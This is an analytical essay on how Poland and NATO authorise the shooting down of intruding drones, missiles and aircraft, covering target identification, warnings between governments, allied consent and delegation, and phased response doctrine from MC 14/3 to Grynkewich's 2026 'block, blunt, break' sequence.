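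Eleven days later he announced that pilots would no longer have to see the target. The new procedure took effect on 1 October and needed no change in the law, according to UNN's *Russian drones over Ukraine have prompted Poland to update its rules*. It replaces visual identification with "positive identification", which means combining several pieces of information until they show with enough certainty what the object is. Interia's *"Strzelanie do obiektów". Wojsko zmienia procedury dla pilotów* gives Tomczyk's examples: the direction from which the object crossed the border, the lack of a correct reply to the electronic query that military aircraft use to recognise friends, matching tracks on several radars, and a speed, altitude and path typical of a cruise missile or drone. Notes From Poland's *Poland changes rules of engagement for firing on foreign aircraft* (2026) reports Tomczyk's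 reason for the change, which is that jet drones and cruise missiles leave very little time to react.

Tomczyk also said that a missing reply or an odd path was not enough by itself to classify an object as hostile, since a Polish or allied aircraft might have a broken transponder, no radio or jammed navigation. Combining clues reduces the risk of misidentifying such an aircraft only if the clues are independent. An electrical failure may put an aircraft off course, silence its radio and stop it from answering the electronic query, so those three clues together would be little better evidence than one. Speed and altitude are better evidence, because a fault seldom makes a light aircraft fly at the speed and altitude of a cruise missile.

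On 30 July, an F-16 pilot shadowing a Russian missile came close to shooting down a friendly Ukrainian MiG-29 that nobody had told him about, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Gen. Ireneusz Nowak nie wyklucza, że 30 lipca mogło dojść do bratobójczego ognia* (2026).

When Poland announced the procedure, officials had not said whether it covered crewed aircraft or whether it applied in NATO's chain of command as well as Poland's, according to Großwald's *Signal No. 155 · Poland to allow shoot-downs without seeing the target* (2026). Tomczyk spoke of "foreign aircraft", but the flight characteristics he listed fit missiles and drones. They would not fit the Russian Mi-8 helicopter that crossed 300 metres into Poland for 42 seconds on 23 September, an incident described in The Kyiv Independent's *Poland to ease rules for shooting down drones, missiles entering from Russia*. The ministry has not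 published how many clues a pilot needs.

Accounts also differ on who decides whether to fire. At the announcement, Tomczyk said that the pilot or the operational commander could order a shot. After he spoke in parliament on 9 October, Portal Obronny's *Zestrzelenie bez kontaktu wzrokowego?* reported that the commander always makes the final decision. Both accounts can be true if the commander authorises the pilot in advance, as Nowak did on 17 September.

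The events of 20 November suggest that jets under NATO command still followed a different rule. Three objects entered Poland during a Russian attack on Ukraine. NATO's air operations centre at Uedem had given a Swedish Gripen pilot a "condition based order" that let him fire on his own judgement once certain conditions were met, according to Fakti.bg's *Swedish Gripen pilot had permission to shoot down missile over Poland*. Nowak told the newspaper Rzeczpospolita that the pilot could not identify the target by eye or with the jet's cameras because of the weather, and he held his fire. Yet the Polish military knew where the missiles had come from and was receiving tracking data from Ukraine, the kind of information that positive identification relies on. Five days later, Tomczyk said that visual identification was NATO's peacetime requirement and that Poland was the first to change it, according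 to TVN24's *Strefa zakazu lotów na wschodzie Polski. "Duża zmiana"*.

A Polish pilot might not have fired either. Antena 3's *ISW: Rusia a încălcat intenționat spațiul aerian al Poloniei* reports that Nowak also said the situation did not meet the conditions in Poland's own rules of engagement. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thinks Poland probably judged a shot more dangerous than letting the objects fall in the countryside, where they hurt nobody. The military first took one of them for a jet drone, but prosecutors later identified all three as Kh-101 cruise missiles, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Three Russian missiles flew into Poland Friday, prosecutors say*. Mistaking a missile for a drone hardly matters to a decision to shoot, unlike mistaking an airliner for either one.

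### Warnings between governments

A government can respond to a warning even when the weapon it has sent cannot. Michaels (2025) writes in *Deterrence Warning Messages*, a guide for NATO, that such a message identifies an action as unacceptable and warns the other side not to take it. The warning may be only a caution, such as an expression of "grave concern", or a threat that names consequences. In a long crisis, governments tend to begin with cautions so that the adversary can back down before committing itself. Michaels thinks that vague cautions are almost certain to fail when time is short.

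A warning's credibility depends partly on who sends it. A joint declaration by NATO's heads of government would be the most credible, followed by statements from ministers and then from the Council's ambassadors. The secretary general's answers at a press conference rank near the bottom. A public threat puts the sender's reputation at stake, while a private one can be more explicit and lets the other side retreat without humiliation. Moving forces at the same time makes either more believable.

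NATO's warnings before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 did badly on most of these criteria. During months of tension, the allies agreed on only three brief statements. The first, in December 2021, threatened "massive consequences" without explaining them, and the second threatened only "significant consequences". The most specific threat was of economic sanctions, which NATO does not control. Neither a summit nor SACEUR issued a warning.

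Michaels concedes that nobody can show that a stronger message would have stopped the invasion. His guidance also comes mostly from failures, because when a war doesn't happen, it is rarely clear why. He quotes the scholar Bettina Renz, who doubts that any threat short of devastating military retaliation would have been credible. If she is right, a better-worded message would have achieved little, because the allies had already decided not to fight for Ukraine.

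He also describes a case in which governments were willing to use force. In July 1995 NATO warned the Bosnian Serbs that it would answer any attack on the town of Goražde with a "substantial and decisive response", and American, British and French officers also delivered the warning privately. A week later NATO's secretary general said that the Serbs had heeded it. The warning specified a place, an action and a military response that NATO could carry out, but the case still does not prove that the Serbs would otherwise have attacked.

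Michaels cites the economist Thomas Schelling's advice to threaten that one "will" act rather than that one "may", because "may" tells the opponent that the decision is still open. In September 2025, Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, told Russia at the UN Security Council that it had been warned and should not complain if an intruder was shot down. VietNamNet's *Ba Lan nới lỏng quy định bắn hạ tên lửa* summarises this more firmly, as a promise to shoot down Russian aircraft that entered Polish airspace. Sikorski's looser wording helped Poland a year later, when it let the Mi-8 go. A firm promise would have forced it to choose between killing a helicopter crew over a 300-metre incursion and breaking its word.

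### Automatic warnings and standing rules

Software could issue the radio warning while a person still decided whether to fire. Within seconds of an aircraft crossing a set boundary, it could broadcast on the emergency frequency in several languages, giving the aircraft's position, altitude and heading so that the crew knew the call was meant for them. The crew of the Iranian airliner that the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in 1988 may not have realised that the ship was calling them. A mistaken call usually does little harm. An automatic call might have reached Korean Air Lines flight 007, whose crew had working radios.

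The case for automating the later steps is weaker. Warning shots can hit someone, and a fighter that cuts across another aircraft can collide with it or provoke it into firing. Even automatic calls could do harm if they came so often that pilots learned to ignore them. They could also mislead the officer who decides whether to fire. An officer who sees "three warnings, no reply" on a screen could take the silence as a reason to shoot, but it is not one if the object is a drone that cannot hear the calls. The display would have to show whether the intruder was likely to have heard them.

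Software could use a hotline between governments to report where and when an object crossed and on what heading, but it should not send threats. Michaels reports research suggesting that threats in leaders' tweets are less credible than formal statements, because the latter normally reflect deliberation inside the government. A threat that no person had considered would presumably be even less credible, unless the adversary believed that the response was automatic too.

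A state can also issue its warning long before anyone crosses the border. Poland is preparing a permanent no-fly zone along its eastern frontier, which Tomczyk hopes will take effect in late December or early January. According to Warszawa w Pigułce's *Rząd szykuje strefę zakazu lotów*, the zone would reach between a dozen and several dozen kilometres inland, and its exact boundaries were still unpublished in late November. Tomczyk said that if an object enters the zone from Ukraine at a certain height and speed, that will be grounds to shoot it down.

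Such a zone keeps innocent aircraft away, so any aircraft inside it is more likely to be hostile. In the earlier example, if it kept out 810 of the 900 innocent aircraft and none of the hostile ones, 53% of those left would be hostile before anyone had made a call. It would also satisfy part of the legal purpose by giving pilots fair notice. But most of the innocent aircraft still inside would be there because their instruments had failed or their crews were lost, and an announcement would not help them. In 1983, aeronautical charts warned that aircraft entering Soviet airspace might be fired on without warning. The crew of flight 007 could have read that before take-off, but they did not know they were in Soviet airspace.

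## Getting allied consent in time

If warnings fail, or there is no time to give one, somebody must agree to the use of force. In NATO that can be an officer at an operations centre or all 32 governments, depending on the size of the step. The governments decide together in the North Atlantic Council, using a procedure that is not in the treaty.

### How the Council agrees

Leo Michel (2024), who directed NATO policy in the US defense secretary's office from 2000 to 2002, describes how NATO makes decisions in *NATO decision-making*, a memo for the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The secretary general, NATO's staff or any member can make a proposal. Before it reaches the Council, officials consult each other in committees, between the national delegations in Brussels, and in the capitals. They look for objections and for wording that would resolve them, and most of the deciding happens at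 this stage.

Ambassadors can't always commit their governments during a meeting. In that case, under NATO's silence procedure, the secretary general may circulate a text that passes unless a member objects in writing before a deadline. An objection normally sends the text back to a committee. NATO does not publish who objected, though governments sometimes leak it.

NATO governments don't vote, so they can't formally abstain, but staying silent has much the same effect. Agreeing to an operation also doesn't oblige a government to take part. In 1999, polls found 95 percent of Greeks opposed to NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia over Kosovo. The Greek government let the decision pass and kept its forces out of the combat missions. Michel thinks it mattered enormously to the Greek government that it could acquiesce without voting yes.

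Soundings are necessary because a single objection can stop a text. If each member had an independent 2 percent chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection would be 22 percent with the original twelve members and 48 percent with 32. Real objections are not independent, because governments talk to one another and a lone objector comes under pressure, but those talks take time.

### How long agreement has taken

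| Case | What the allies agreed on | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | That Article 5 would apply if the attack came from abroad | About a day |
| The same attacks | Eight measures to help the United States | 23 days |
| Türkiye's request, February 2003 | Plans to defend it against Iraq | Several days |
| Drones over Poland, September 2025 | Holding Article 4 consultations | Same day |
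| The same drones | A new air defence operation | Two days |
| MiG-31s over Estonia, September 2025 | Holding Article 4 consultations | Four days |
| The same MiG-31s | New rules for the Baltic air mission | Almost ten months |

The drones entered Poland on the night of 9–10 September 2025, most of them from Belarus. A Polish presidential adviser counted 21, while Poland's report to the UN Security Council listed 19 violations. DroneXL reported that Polish F-16s and Dutch F-35s shot down at least three of them, or four according to Prime Minister Donald Tusk. It was the first time a NATO member had fired on Russian drones or aircraft since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Poland asked for Article 4 consultations, and two days later NATO launched Eastern Sentry, an operation to strengthen air defences along its eastern flank.

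The raid was over before the ambassadors met, so a faster Council would not have stopped any of the drones. It could only have affected how the allies prepared for the next raid. The same is true of the MiG-31s, and the allies probably waited four days before that meeting more by choice than because they couldn't meet sooner.

The quick decision in 2001 committed the allies to little. Practical help, including NATO radar aircraft to patrol American airspace, waited until 4 October, two days after the allies had established that the attack came from abroad.

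The 2003 case was slower for political reasons. Türkiye feared an attack from Iraq and asked the Council to order plans for its defence. France, Germany and Belgium, which opposed the coming war against Iraq, objected. After several days, Germany and Belgium agreed to move the request to the Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat and which quickly approved it. NATO dissolved that committee in 2010, after France had rejoined the alliance's military structure, so allies would have to resolve a deadlock another way today.

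### What governments and commanders can do without the Council

The Council must agree before the alliance can launch an operation, apply Article 5 collectively, or adopt defence plans and rules of engagement. A state under attack does not have to wait for that agreement to defend itself, as Ben Hodges, a former commander of US Army forces in Europe, said in the Baltic News interview *Estonia does not need permission to defend itself*. Other states can help the victim if it asks them to. Michel notes that even in the case of a nuclear strike, the United States would keep the option of acting alone if the allies could not agree in time. A member that blocks consensus can stop NATO from acting as an organisation and from using its headquarters and shared radar aircraft, but it cannot stop other members from acting on their own.

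NATO commanders may do whatever the Council and the contributing governments have already allowed. Oana Lungescu, a former NATO spokesperson, pointed out in the Carnegie Endowment discussion that the defence plans activated on the day of Russia's full-scale invasion gave SACEUR broad authority. She cited the shooting over Poland as evidence. DefenseScoop's *NATO rewriting integrated air defense plans for the first time in decades* (2026) reports that General Grynkewich later told the US Senate the Dutch jets were flying under NATO command.

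The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg describes two precedents for this kind of delegation in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Until 1978, NATO analysts thought that the Soviet Union and its allies would need 30 days to prepare an invasion, which would leave NATO's leaders a week to choose a response. After Soviet forces modernised, analysts cut the estimate to 14 days, which would leave leaders only four days to decide. NATO gave its senior commanders more power to order defensive measures by themselves, improved its communications and held more alert exercises. Later, when it built a ballistic missile defence, it considered letting lower-level commanders launch interceptors under agreed rules, because an incoming missile would leave no time for consultation.

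In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, NATO air defences intercepted Iranian ballistic missiles over Türkiye on four days, according to the Turkish defence ministry. Nobody has said publicly who authorised each interception. But such missiles arrive within minutes, so the Council cannot have discussed any of them while they were in flight. The allies had already settled how interceptions would be authorised, months before they changed the rules for the Baltic.

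### Different rules on one front

National caveats meant that jets a few hundred kilometres apart could be under different authority. The Dutch pilots could fire over Poland in September 2025. That same month, the Tallinn think tank ICDS (2025) wrote that governments supplying aircraft to the Baltic mission still had the final say over their use of lethal force. Only about 80 km of sea separates Helsinki from Tallinn. Yet during the MiG-31 incursion, Finland's own rules barred its jets from Estonian airspace, the Estonian politician Urmas Paet complained in The Baltic Times' *Europe must abandon pointless restrictions to boost its defense capabilities*.

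Caveats complicate the choice of aircraft. Suppose one pair of fighters can reach a drone in four minutes but cannot fire until a minister consents, which takes ten minutes in all, while another pair takes nine minutes to arrive and is allowed to fire on arrival. If the controller knows this, he sends the second pair, although it is farther away. If he does not, he may send the nearer pair and lose a minute, or lose the drone if the minister does not answer.

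The aircraft belong to visiting contingents, so the rules can also change when one contingent replaces another, even if the threat stays the same. On 31 July 2026, a Turkish contingent took over from a Portuguese one at Estonia's Ämari base for four months, and any caveats there since then have been Türkiye's.

Governments have reasons for keeping these restrictions. German law requires a parliamentary majority for some deployments outside NATO territory, and Hungarian law requires two thirds. A government that could not limit the use of its aircraft might decide not to send them. In Afghanistan, some allied commanders complained that caveats left their own troops with too much of the danger. Michel reports that the number of caveats fell after NATO commanders applied public and private pressure. He also concedes that the consensus rule may have made caveats easier to impose. A government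 can agree to a mission with less trouble at home if it knows its forces will do only part of it.

### The reform of 2026

Allies had been discussing whether to loosen their caveats since at least October 2025. Early in 2026, Grynkewich put his proposals to the 32 ambassadors. In March he told the Senate that NATO was rewriting its standing air and missile defence plan for the first time in decades and expected to finish by summer. The Iranian missiles strengthened the case for alliance-wide rules.

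The shoot-downs over Estonia on 19 May and Latvia on 8 June came before the new rules. The Baltic mission had not fired a shot in the 22 years before the first of these. On 29 May, a Russian attack drone hit an apartment block in Galați, Romania, after about four minutes in Romanian airspace. It injured two residents, the first people hurt on allied territory by such an incursion.

By 12 June, after months of negotiation, the allies expected to approve a proposal at their July summit in Ankara. It would give SACEUR more freedom to move air defences and set their readiness, and would make ballistic missile defence part of the same mission as the fighters. The Czech site natoaktual.cz reported that the existing rules were written for conventional military aircraft, which made it harder to respond quickly to low-flying drones. A NATO official told Politico that governments always look to NATO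 when a drone arrives, but that the alliance "needs nations to do their part" by dropping their restrictions.

The Baltic leaders announced the decision on 8 July. Lithuania's president, Gitanas Nausėda, explained that air policing was "meant for peacetime", when fighters respond to incidents by escorting the intruder, and that the present situation was not entirely peaceful (Euromaidan Press, *NATO jets over the Baltics get authority to shoot down*). The air defence mission officially replaced air policing on 1 August (Estonian Defence Forces, *Turkish Air Force took over the NATO Baltic air defence mission*). In September the Lithuanian defence ministry confirmed the change and said the jets were now part of NATO's broader air defence mission (Daily Baltic, *NATO shifted Baltic air policing to air defence mission in August*, 2026).

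Public accounts broadly agree that SACEUR now holds the authority to engage and delegates it through the operations centre at Uedem to the pilot. According to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, citing Reuters, Estonian defence minister Hanno Pevkur said that Uedem would decide whether to intercept or destroy targets. Pilots do not need further political approval from the capitals to destroy objects that pose a direct threat. Estonian World's *Why NATO held fire on Russian jets* reports that Uedem was already directing the aircraft before the reform, including the jets that intercepted the MiG-31s. The reform seems to have given Uedem the added power to order a shot.

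The rest is secret, so outsiders do not know what counts as a direct threat, whether a pilot may fire on a crewed aircraft without asking permission, or which governments still attach caveats to the use of their jets. They also do not know how much of the June proposal survived, but the Lithuanian ministry says NATO can now deploy air defences more flexibly, which suggests that a good part of it did.

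### The first cases under the new rules

On 15 September 2026, Italian Eurofighters shot down a drone over Lithuania that had come from Belarus. A NATO official said that Uedem had coordinated the operation (News' *NATO says jets shoot down drone over Lithuanian airspace* (2026)). The Lithuanian military noticed the drone around midnight, and the jets shot it down at about 12.20 a.m. (Daily Baltic's *Lithuanian military withholds conclusions after drone shot down* (2026)). The head of Lithuania's crisis centre, however, said that the drone had been in the country for about half an hour (Daily Baltic's *NATO fighters destroy drone over Kaišiadorys district* (2026)).

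Either figure is longer than the fourteen minutes over Estonia in May, before the reform. But the Romanian jets in May were already in the air and the Italians had to take off, so the comparison doesn't show that the reform failed. The Italians' base at Šiauliai is roughly 130 km from Kaišiadorys, where the drone came down, which is a flight of almost nine minutes at 900 km/h. Getting airborne and flying there probably used up most of the twenty minutes, so faster permission could have saved little time.

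The new powers did not help a month later, on 18 October, when Italian jets took off after another drone and bad weather kept the pilots from identifying it by eye. The drone exploded over northern Lithuania and its debris dented a moving car but hurt no one, according to News' *Italian NATO jets scrambled after drone enters Lithuanian airspace, damages car* (2026). Officials thought the drone was most likely Ukrainian. The Swedish pilot over Poland in November was in a similar position, with conditional permission to fire but no view of the target.

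### The case for slow consent

Michel defends consensus by arguing that NATO's delays come mostly from political disagreement, which a different procedure would not remove. He considers two alternatives. In one, the Council would still approve an operation by consensus, but a committee of the countries contributing forces would run it. That would speed up daily decisions, but some allies might send a token force to get a seat, and others might stop investing in forces they could rely on the contributors to provide. In the other, a large enough majority could launch an operation over the objections of a few. He thinks it is probably impossible to find a voting formula that all members would accept and that would guarantee the United States could never be outvoted. Changing the rule would also require consensus.

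His record of cases partly supports him. Most of the cases are proposals that reached the Council, but by his own account most of the deciding happens earlier. A proposal that officials drop after a few discouraging telephone calls leaves little trace, so the rule may stop more proposals than the known disputes suggest. Consensus can also weaken a decision without blocking it. NATO's vague warnings to Russia before February 2022 may be an example, although the allies' unwillingness to fight would have limited any text.

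Slow consent does have benefits. If 32 governments have accepted a decision, an adversary finds it harder to isolate the country that carried it out. Each government has also had time to prepare its parliament, and all of them share the blame if the decision goes wrong.

Delegation changes which allies bear the risk. If an Italian pilot acting on Uedem's orders shoots down a crewed Russian jet over Lithuania, Russia may retaliate against Lithuania, Italy or the base in Germany. Thirty-two governments could then face a crisis that none of them had discussed. Großwald similarly argues that if a pilot misidentifies a target over Vilnius, the alliance's military command is now responsible for the error, rather than a single national government.

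The governments consented in July to a category of cases, and some of them might have refused this particular one. They can reduce this risk by delegating narrowly. Grynkewich has said that shooting down a drone is "a much easier decision" than firing on a crewed aircraft, which carries a higher risk of escalation. A delegation could therefore cover drones and missiles while leaving crewed aircraft to a higher authority, except in self-defence. This would cause little delay where speed matters most, since an alliance can usually escort intruding crewed jets away.

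The reform also went further than Michel expected in 2024, when he suggested that SACEUR might get the authority to move forces and raise their readiness while the Council still decided whether to use them. Two years later, the allies had agreed by consensus to delegate the use of force itself over the Baltic. Reaching that agreement took almost ten months and may save a few minutes per incident, which is reasonable if incidents keep happening.

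### How AI may strain allied decisions

Lin-Greenberg's article is about what happens to this system when both sides use AI. He expects trouble in joint operations because some allies will have much better AI than others and governments dislike sharing the data it needs. But his argument about decisions is more relevant to consent.

AI can shorten the time allies have for debate, because an adversary may act faster and the allies' own systems may find targets faster. Lin-Greenberg gives the example of a warning that a rival is about to move its mobile missile launchers out of their garrisons. Allies who disagree about the response would have to agree on one before the launchers disperse. Without the better intelligence, they would not have known that they had a decision to make or a deadline for making it.

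Allies may also trust the same system to different degrees. If the software cannot explain why it classified an object as hostile, one minister may accept the result and another may want an analyst to check it. Lin-Greenberg cites a 2018 survey in which 43 percent of respondents in Turkey and 40 percent in Poland said they trusted AI, against 25 percent in the United States, 21 percent in Canada and 17 percent in South Korea. The survey is weak evidence of how a Council meeting would go, because it is old and covers the general public, and ministers and officers who have used a system in exercises may think differently.

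Finally, an adversary could use AI to turn allies against each other, for instance with a fake recording of a president doubting the alliance. The fake only has to be believed until the decision is made, so one that takes three hours to disprove can succeed if the decision is due in two.

Lin-Greenberg recommends delegating authority in advance, running exercises and making agreements on sharing data. He warns that junior commanders may use force in ways their governments did not want, and that giving more people the power to fire gives an adversary more people to deceive. A forged order to one operations centre could do harm that a forged speech to 32 governments could not, because the governments would check with each other.

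Most of this was prediction in 2020, and Lin-Greenberg presented it as a framework for later research. NATO has since moved towards the conditions he described. *The Ankara Summit Declaration* commits the allies to a shared "warfighting cloud" and to "adopting powerful AI models". Shared data could reduce disputes about facts, though a government that distrusts the model would still have to be persuaded.

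Few people propose that software should replace the Council. Andrea Gilli of the NATO Defense College, summarising an expert discussion in the volume by Lucarelli, Marrone and Moro (2021), *NATO Decision-Making in the Age of Big Data and Artificial Intelligence*, thought this unlikely any time soon. One technical reason was that machine learning needed plenty of data, and political judgement could not easily be turned into data. That argument is weaker now, because current models can discuss a new political problem without a database of earlier ones. But governments are still reluctant to give up control, and improvements in the models are no reason for them to accept being bound by a model's decision.

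### How much delegation can solve

In the earlier example of a town 60 km from the border, delegation cut authorisation from five minutes to one, which raised the speed of the fastest drone the defenders could stop from 225 km/h to 300 km/h. An instant automated rule raised it to 327 km/h, so delegation gave about three quarters of the improvement that automation would. If reaching a minister took 20 minutes instead of five, the defenders could stop drones flying at only up to 116 km/h without delegation, and delegation would give almost nine tenths of the improvement.

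The published incidents fit this fairly well. Since August 2026, allied jets have shot down one drone over Lithuania, and a person made that decision. In the two failures described here, in October and November, the pilots could not identify the target. A machine with permission to fire would have faced the same bad weather and needed other evidence, such as radar tracks. An officer on the ground could also use that evidence, as Poland's national rules now allow. At Galați, four minutes would have been enough for a delegated decision, but not for a fighter that still had to take off.

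Delegating the authority to fire helps less against a large raid. In September 2025, Poland and its allies shot down three or four of about 20 drones, even though the Dutch pilots already had that authority. Public accounts do not show whether the pilots chose to let the others go or could not reach them. In a raid of 200 drones, officers would have to approve targets in groups or leave approval to a rule. When a missile leaves a minute or less to respond, even an officer with full authority may have time only to confirm what the computer has already calculated.

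None of this delegation covers the response to a land attack, because no ally has given SACEUR the power to take it to war.

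## Responding in phases

If an army crossed an allied border, the troops in its path could fire back in self-defence, but governments would have to decide how far the fighting should go. For almost sixty years NATO has planned a phased response, in which governments make that decision in stages.

### What each step is for

Each step in a phased response has an ordinary military purpose, such as stopping tanks at a river. It also shows that the alliance will fight, while keeping something worse in reserve. The opponent therefore has time to stop and a reason to do so, because the next step will hurt more. An alliance that used everything on the first day would lose this advantage, since an enemy who has already suffered the worst gains little by stopping. Phasing also suits a group of 32 governments, because some that would refuse to bomb bases in Russia on the first morning would agree to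 defend a town in Lithuania.

A phased response, like a warning shot, works only if the opponent notices the step, reads it as the alliance intended, and can halt its own forces before the next one. Suppose an alliance destroys one of six bridges behind an invading army and spares the other five as a sign of restraint. The invader's generals may think the loss was an accident. They may recognise the strike but conclude that the alliance is short of missiles. Or they may understand the signal but order a halt that reaches the front after the alliance has destroyed the other five bridges.

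### Flexible response

NATO's 1957 strategy relied on using nuclear weapons early, even against a large conventional attack. That threat became hard to believe once Soviet missiles could reach American cities. NATO replaced the strategy with one that became known as flexible response, set out in MC 14/3. The allies' military chiefs approved MC 14/3 in September 1967, ministers adopted it that December, and it took effect in January 1968.

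NATO's *Final Decision on MC 14/3* (1968) describes three types of response. In direct defence, the allies defeat an attack at the level the enemy has chosen. In deliberate escalation, they widen or intensify the fighting to weaken the enemy's will, for example by opening another front, using a nuclear weapon as a demonstration, or making selective nuclear strikes on military targets. The general nuclear response is a massive strike on the enemy's nuclear forces, other military targets and, as required, cities and industry. The allies would start with direct defence unless the enemy began with a major nuclear attack, in which case they would go straight to the general nuclear response.

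The chiefs expected governments to have time to consult during a full-scale conventional invasion, and they required consultation in the Council before any nuclear reply to a smaller attack. They thought the possibilities for consultation would be "extremely limited" after an unmistakable nuclear attack. They also recognised that troops would have to fight while governments were still deciding about mobilisation and reinforcements, so the doctrine allowed from the start for fighting to move faster than political decisions.

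No war ever tested it. The Soviet Union did not attack NATO, but it may never have intended to. The nearest evidence comes from an American bombing campaign and a war game.

### The bombing of North Vietnam

In March 1965 the United States began bombing North Vietnam to make it stop supporting the insurgency in the South. President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers controlled the choice of targets from Washington. They started in the southern part of North Vietnam, moved towards Hanoi over many months, and held back some of the most valuable targets as a threat. McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, had recommended a campaign of this kind in February and put its chances of success somewhere between 25 and 75 percent.

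Johnson also gave the North time to stop. In May 1965 he halted the bombing for about five days and sent a message explaining why, but North Vietnam's embassy in Moscow returned it. A 37-day pause that winter did not bring negotiations either. Meanwhile the North installed Soviet anti-aircraft missiles, dispersed its fuel and sent more troops south. In the summer of 1966, scientists working for the US Defense Department found no measurable direct effect of the bombing on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South at its current level. Johnson ended the campaign in November 1968, and the war went on until 1975.

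An opponent can fully understand a phased response and still decide to endure the next step. North Vietnam's leaders almost certainly noticed Johnson's bombing, and they could have halted their forces. They probably also read his restraint correctly, as a sign that he did not want to invade the North and bring China into the war. The campaign failed because uniting the country mattered more to them than anything Johnson seemed willing to destroy.

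Many American air commanders concluded instead that Johnson should have struck hard at the beginning. They point to December 1972, when eleven days of heavy bombing around Hanoi and Haiphong came shortly before a peace agreement. But by then the United States was asking for much less and had accepted that Northern troops could stay in the South, so the comparison does not show that a heavy blow would have worked in 1965.

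NATO is in a better position than Johnson was in one respect. His bombing of North Vietnam depended mainly on persuading Hanoi, while troops who hold a river crossing keep the enemy out whether or not its leaders change their minds.

### Proud Prophet

In 1983 the Pentagon tested NATO's doctrine in a secret war game called Proud Prophet. The economist Thomas Schelling had suggested the game and led the umpires. Several hundred officers and officials took part. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, secretly made the top American decisions through stand-ins. The fighting phase ran round the clock for 12 days.

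The Pentagon has declassified the after-action report but blacked out much of it, including the findings. War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article from the US Army War College, therefore reconstructs the game mainly from the accounts of two insiders, Paul Bracken, who chronicled it, and Phillip Karber, who helped create it. The Soviet team first used a biological agent against Bonn, the West German capital. NATO took four days to identify the attacker. The Soviet team then invaded and used chemical weapons on NATO's air bases. When its troops started to break through, Weinberger ordered the use of small nuclear artillery shells.

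The American side assumed that limited nuclear strikes would lead the Soviets to accept a ceasefire, but the Soviets replied in kind. The front stabilised, but both sides went on to use larger nuclear weapons against ports and bridges across Europe, and then strategic weapons against military targets, including a naval base and an air base in the Kaliningrad region. Each side explained its actions over a hotline, but neither believed the other. Following MC 14/3, Weinberger finally ordered the general nuclear response, and the game ended with half a billion dead.

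The main failure was that the enemy misread each step. According to the after-action report, as quoted in War Room, signals that one side thinks are simple and clear are hard for the other to understand, even in a game. Americans played both sides, so they did not even have to overcome a difference in language or political system. But the Soviet team followed Soviet war plans as American experts understood them, and real Soviet leaders might have stopped. A single game shows that this path was possible but is weak evidence of how likely it was. Weinberger and Vessey took the game seriously enough to discard the early use of nuclear weapons and several other ideas.

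This could happen without computers acting faster than the players, who already lacked time to collect and analyse information at the pace of 1983. Faster weapons would worsen a shortage of time that would exist even with slower ones.

### Block, blunt and break

On 12 October 2026 General Grynkewich presented a new sequence, which he calls a "theory of victory", at a security conference in Warsaw. TVN24's *"Strategia zwycięstwa". Generał Alexus Grynkewich* reports that he described it as a shared vision of how to win rather than a plan in the military sense, and said that a classified version had been ready for about three months. The table follows Portal Obronny's account of the speech, *Lekcja z Ukrainy, ale potęga NATO. Gen. Grynkewicha*.

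| Phase | What allied forces would do | What starts it |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Ground troops hold the attack where it meets them and pin down the enemy's formations, while air and naval forces win the freedom to operate | An armed attack |
| Blunt | Sensors, autonomous systems and coordinated strikes rob the attack of its momentum and break up its formations | The attack continues |
| Break | Strikes on the attacking force and on everything that supports, supplies or controls it | The enemy presses on or commits its reserves |

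Grynkewich said that NATO neither sought nor needed Russia's strategic defeat, because defeating the forces sent against the allies would be enough. He argues that if the allies strike only the system that is attacking them, and not the Russian state as a whole, they have no need to escalate and the "burden of escalation" falls on the aggressor. NATO's military chiefs used the same phrase in 1967 about a successful direct defence. The new sequence closely resembles direct defence, which relies on physically stopping the attack. The published version contains no nuclear step, according to UNN's *NATO’s new plan envisages strikes on targets deep in Russia’s rear*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

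Public accounts disagree about when the allies would attack the enemy's command. In the speech, these attacks come last. Berliner Zeitung's *Nato-General Grynkewich stellt neue Strategie gegen Russland vor*, citing Reuters, confirms that they would follow the enemy's decision to press on or commit reserves. But in another Wall Street Journal report, carried by Mint, long-range missiles would strike command posts and air defences in Kaliningrad, near St Petersburg and in Belarus while drones and ground robots were still absorbing the first attack in an "autonomous zone". The Straits Times' *NATO drafts plan to defeat Russian attack with drones and AI* (2026) carries a Bloomberg account of an unclassified draft, in which the allies would target the enemy's command once they had gained freedom of manoeuvre, to win quickly and overwhelmingly.

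The order matters a great deal because Russia's leaders have a chance to avoid the strikes only if their own decision to press on triggers them. If NATO's progress is the trigger, stopping the tanks gains Russia nothing, and the alliance has used its threat before the threat could persuade anyone. The classified version may settle this, but Russian planners have to work from what they can read or steal. Even Defence24, a friendly specialist outlet, lists blunting before blocking in *NATO's Theory of Victory. Gen. Grynkewich explains*.

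The limit on targets is also unclear. UNN quotes Poland's General Nowak as saying that in an armed confrontation with Russia "we would definitely want to strike its defense-industrial complex". A drone factory certainly supports an attack, and the power station that supplies the factory supports it less directly. If "everything that supports" the attack includes targets like the power station, Moscow may not see the aim as limited.

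An opponent must also believe that the last phase is possible. Mint reports that Europe is short of ATACMS, an American missile suited to such strikes, because the United States has sent munitions to the Middle East. Grynkewich said he was very comfortable with the stocks, though no commander would turn down more. According to Новини.LIVE's *WSJ*, European countries have announced at least 48 projects for cheap cruise missiles, but some may take years to produce weapons.

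### Attacks that never reach the first phase

The sequence starts with an armed attack. *Teoria Victoriei lansată de NATO și două întrebări fară răspuns*, a commentary in Adevărul, calls this the sequence's weak point because Russia's sabotage campaign stays below that level. It argues that the scheme is suited to stopping columns of tanks but would do little against arsonists whom Russia recruits online. Grynkewich considers a major attack unlikely while Russian forces are tied down in Ukraine, but he does not rule out something smaller.

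He recommends responding to sabotage by identifying both the people who order it and those who carry it out. This would help the attacked country meet the legal requirements for a response and show Russia that its networks are less anonymous than it thought. Because he believes Russia wants to break Western support for Ukraine, he also recommends paying for more weapons for Kyiv. The draft that Bloomberg saw treats countering such attacks as part of deterrence.

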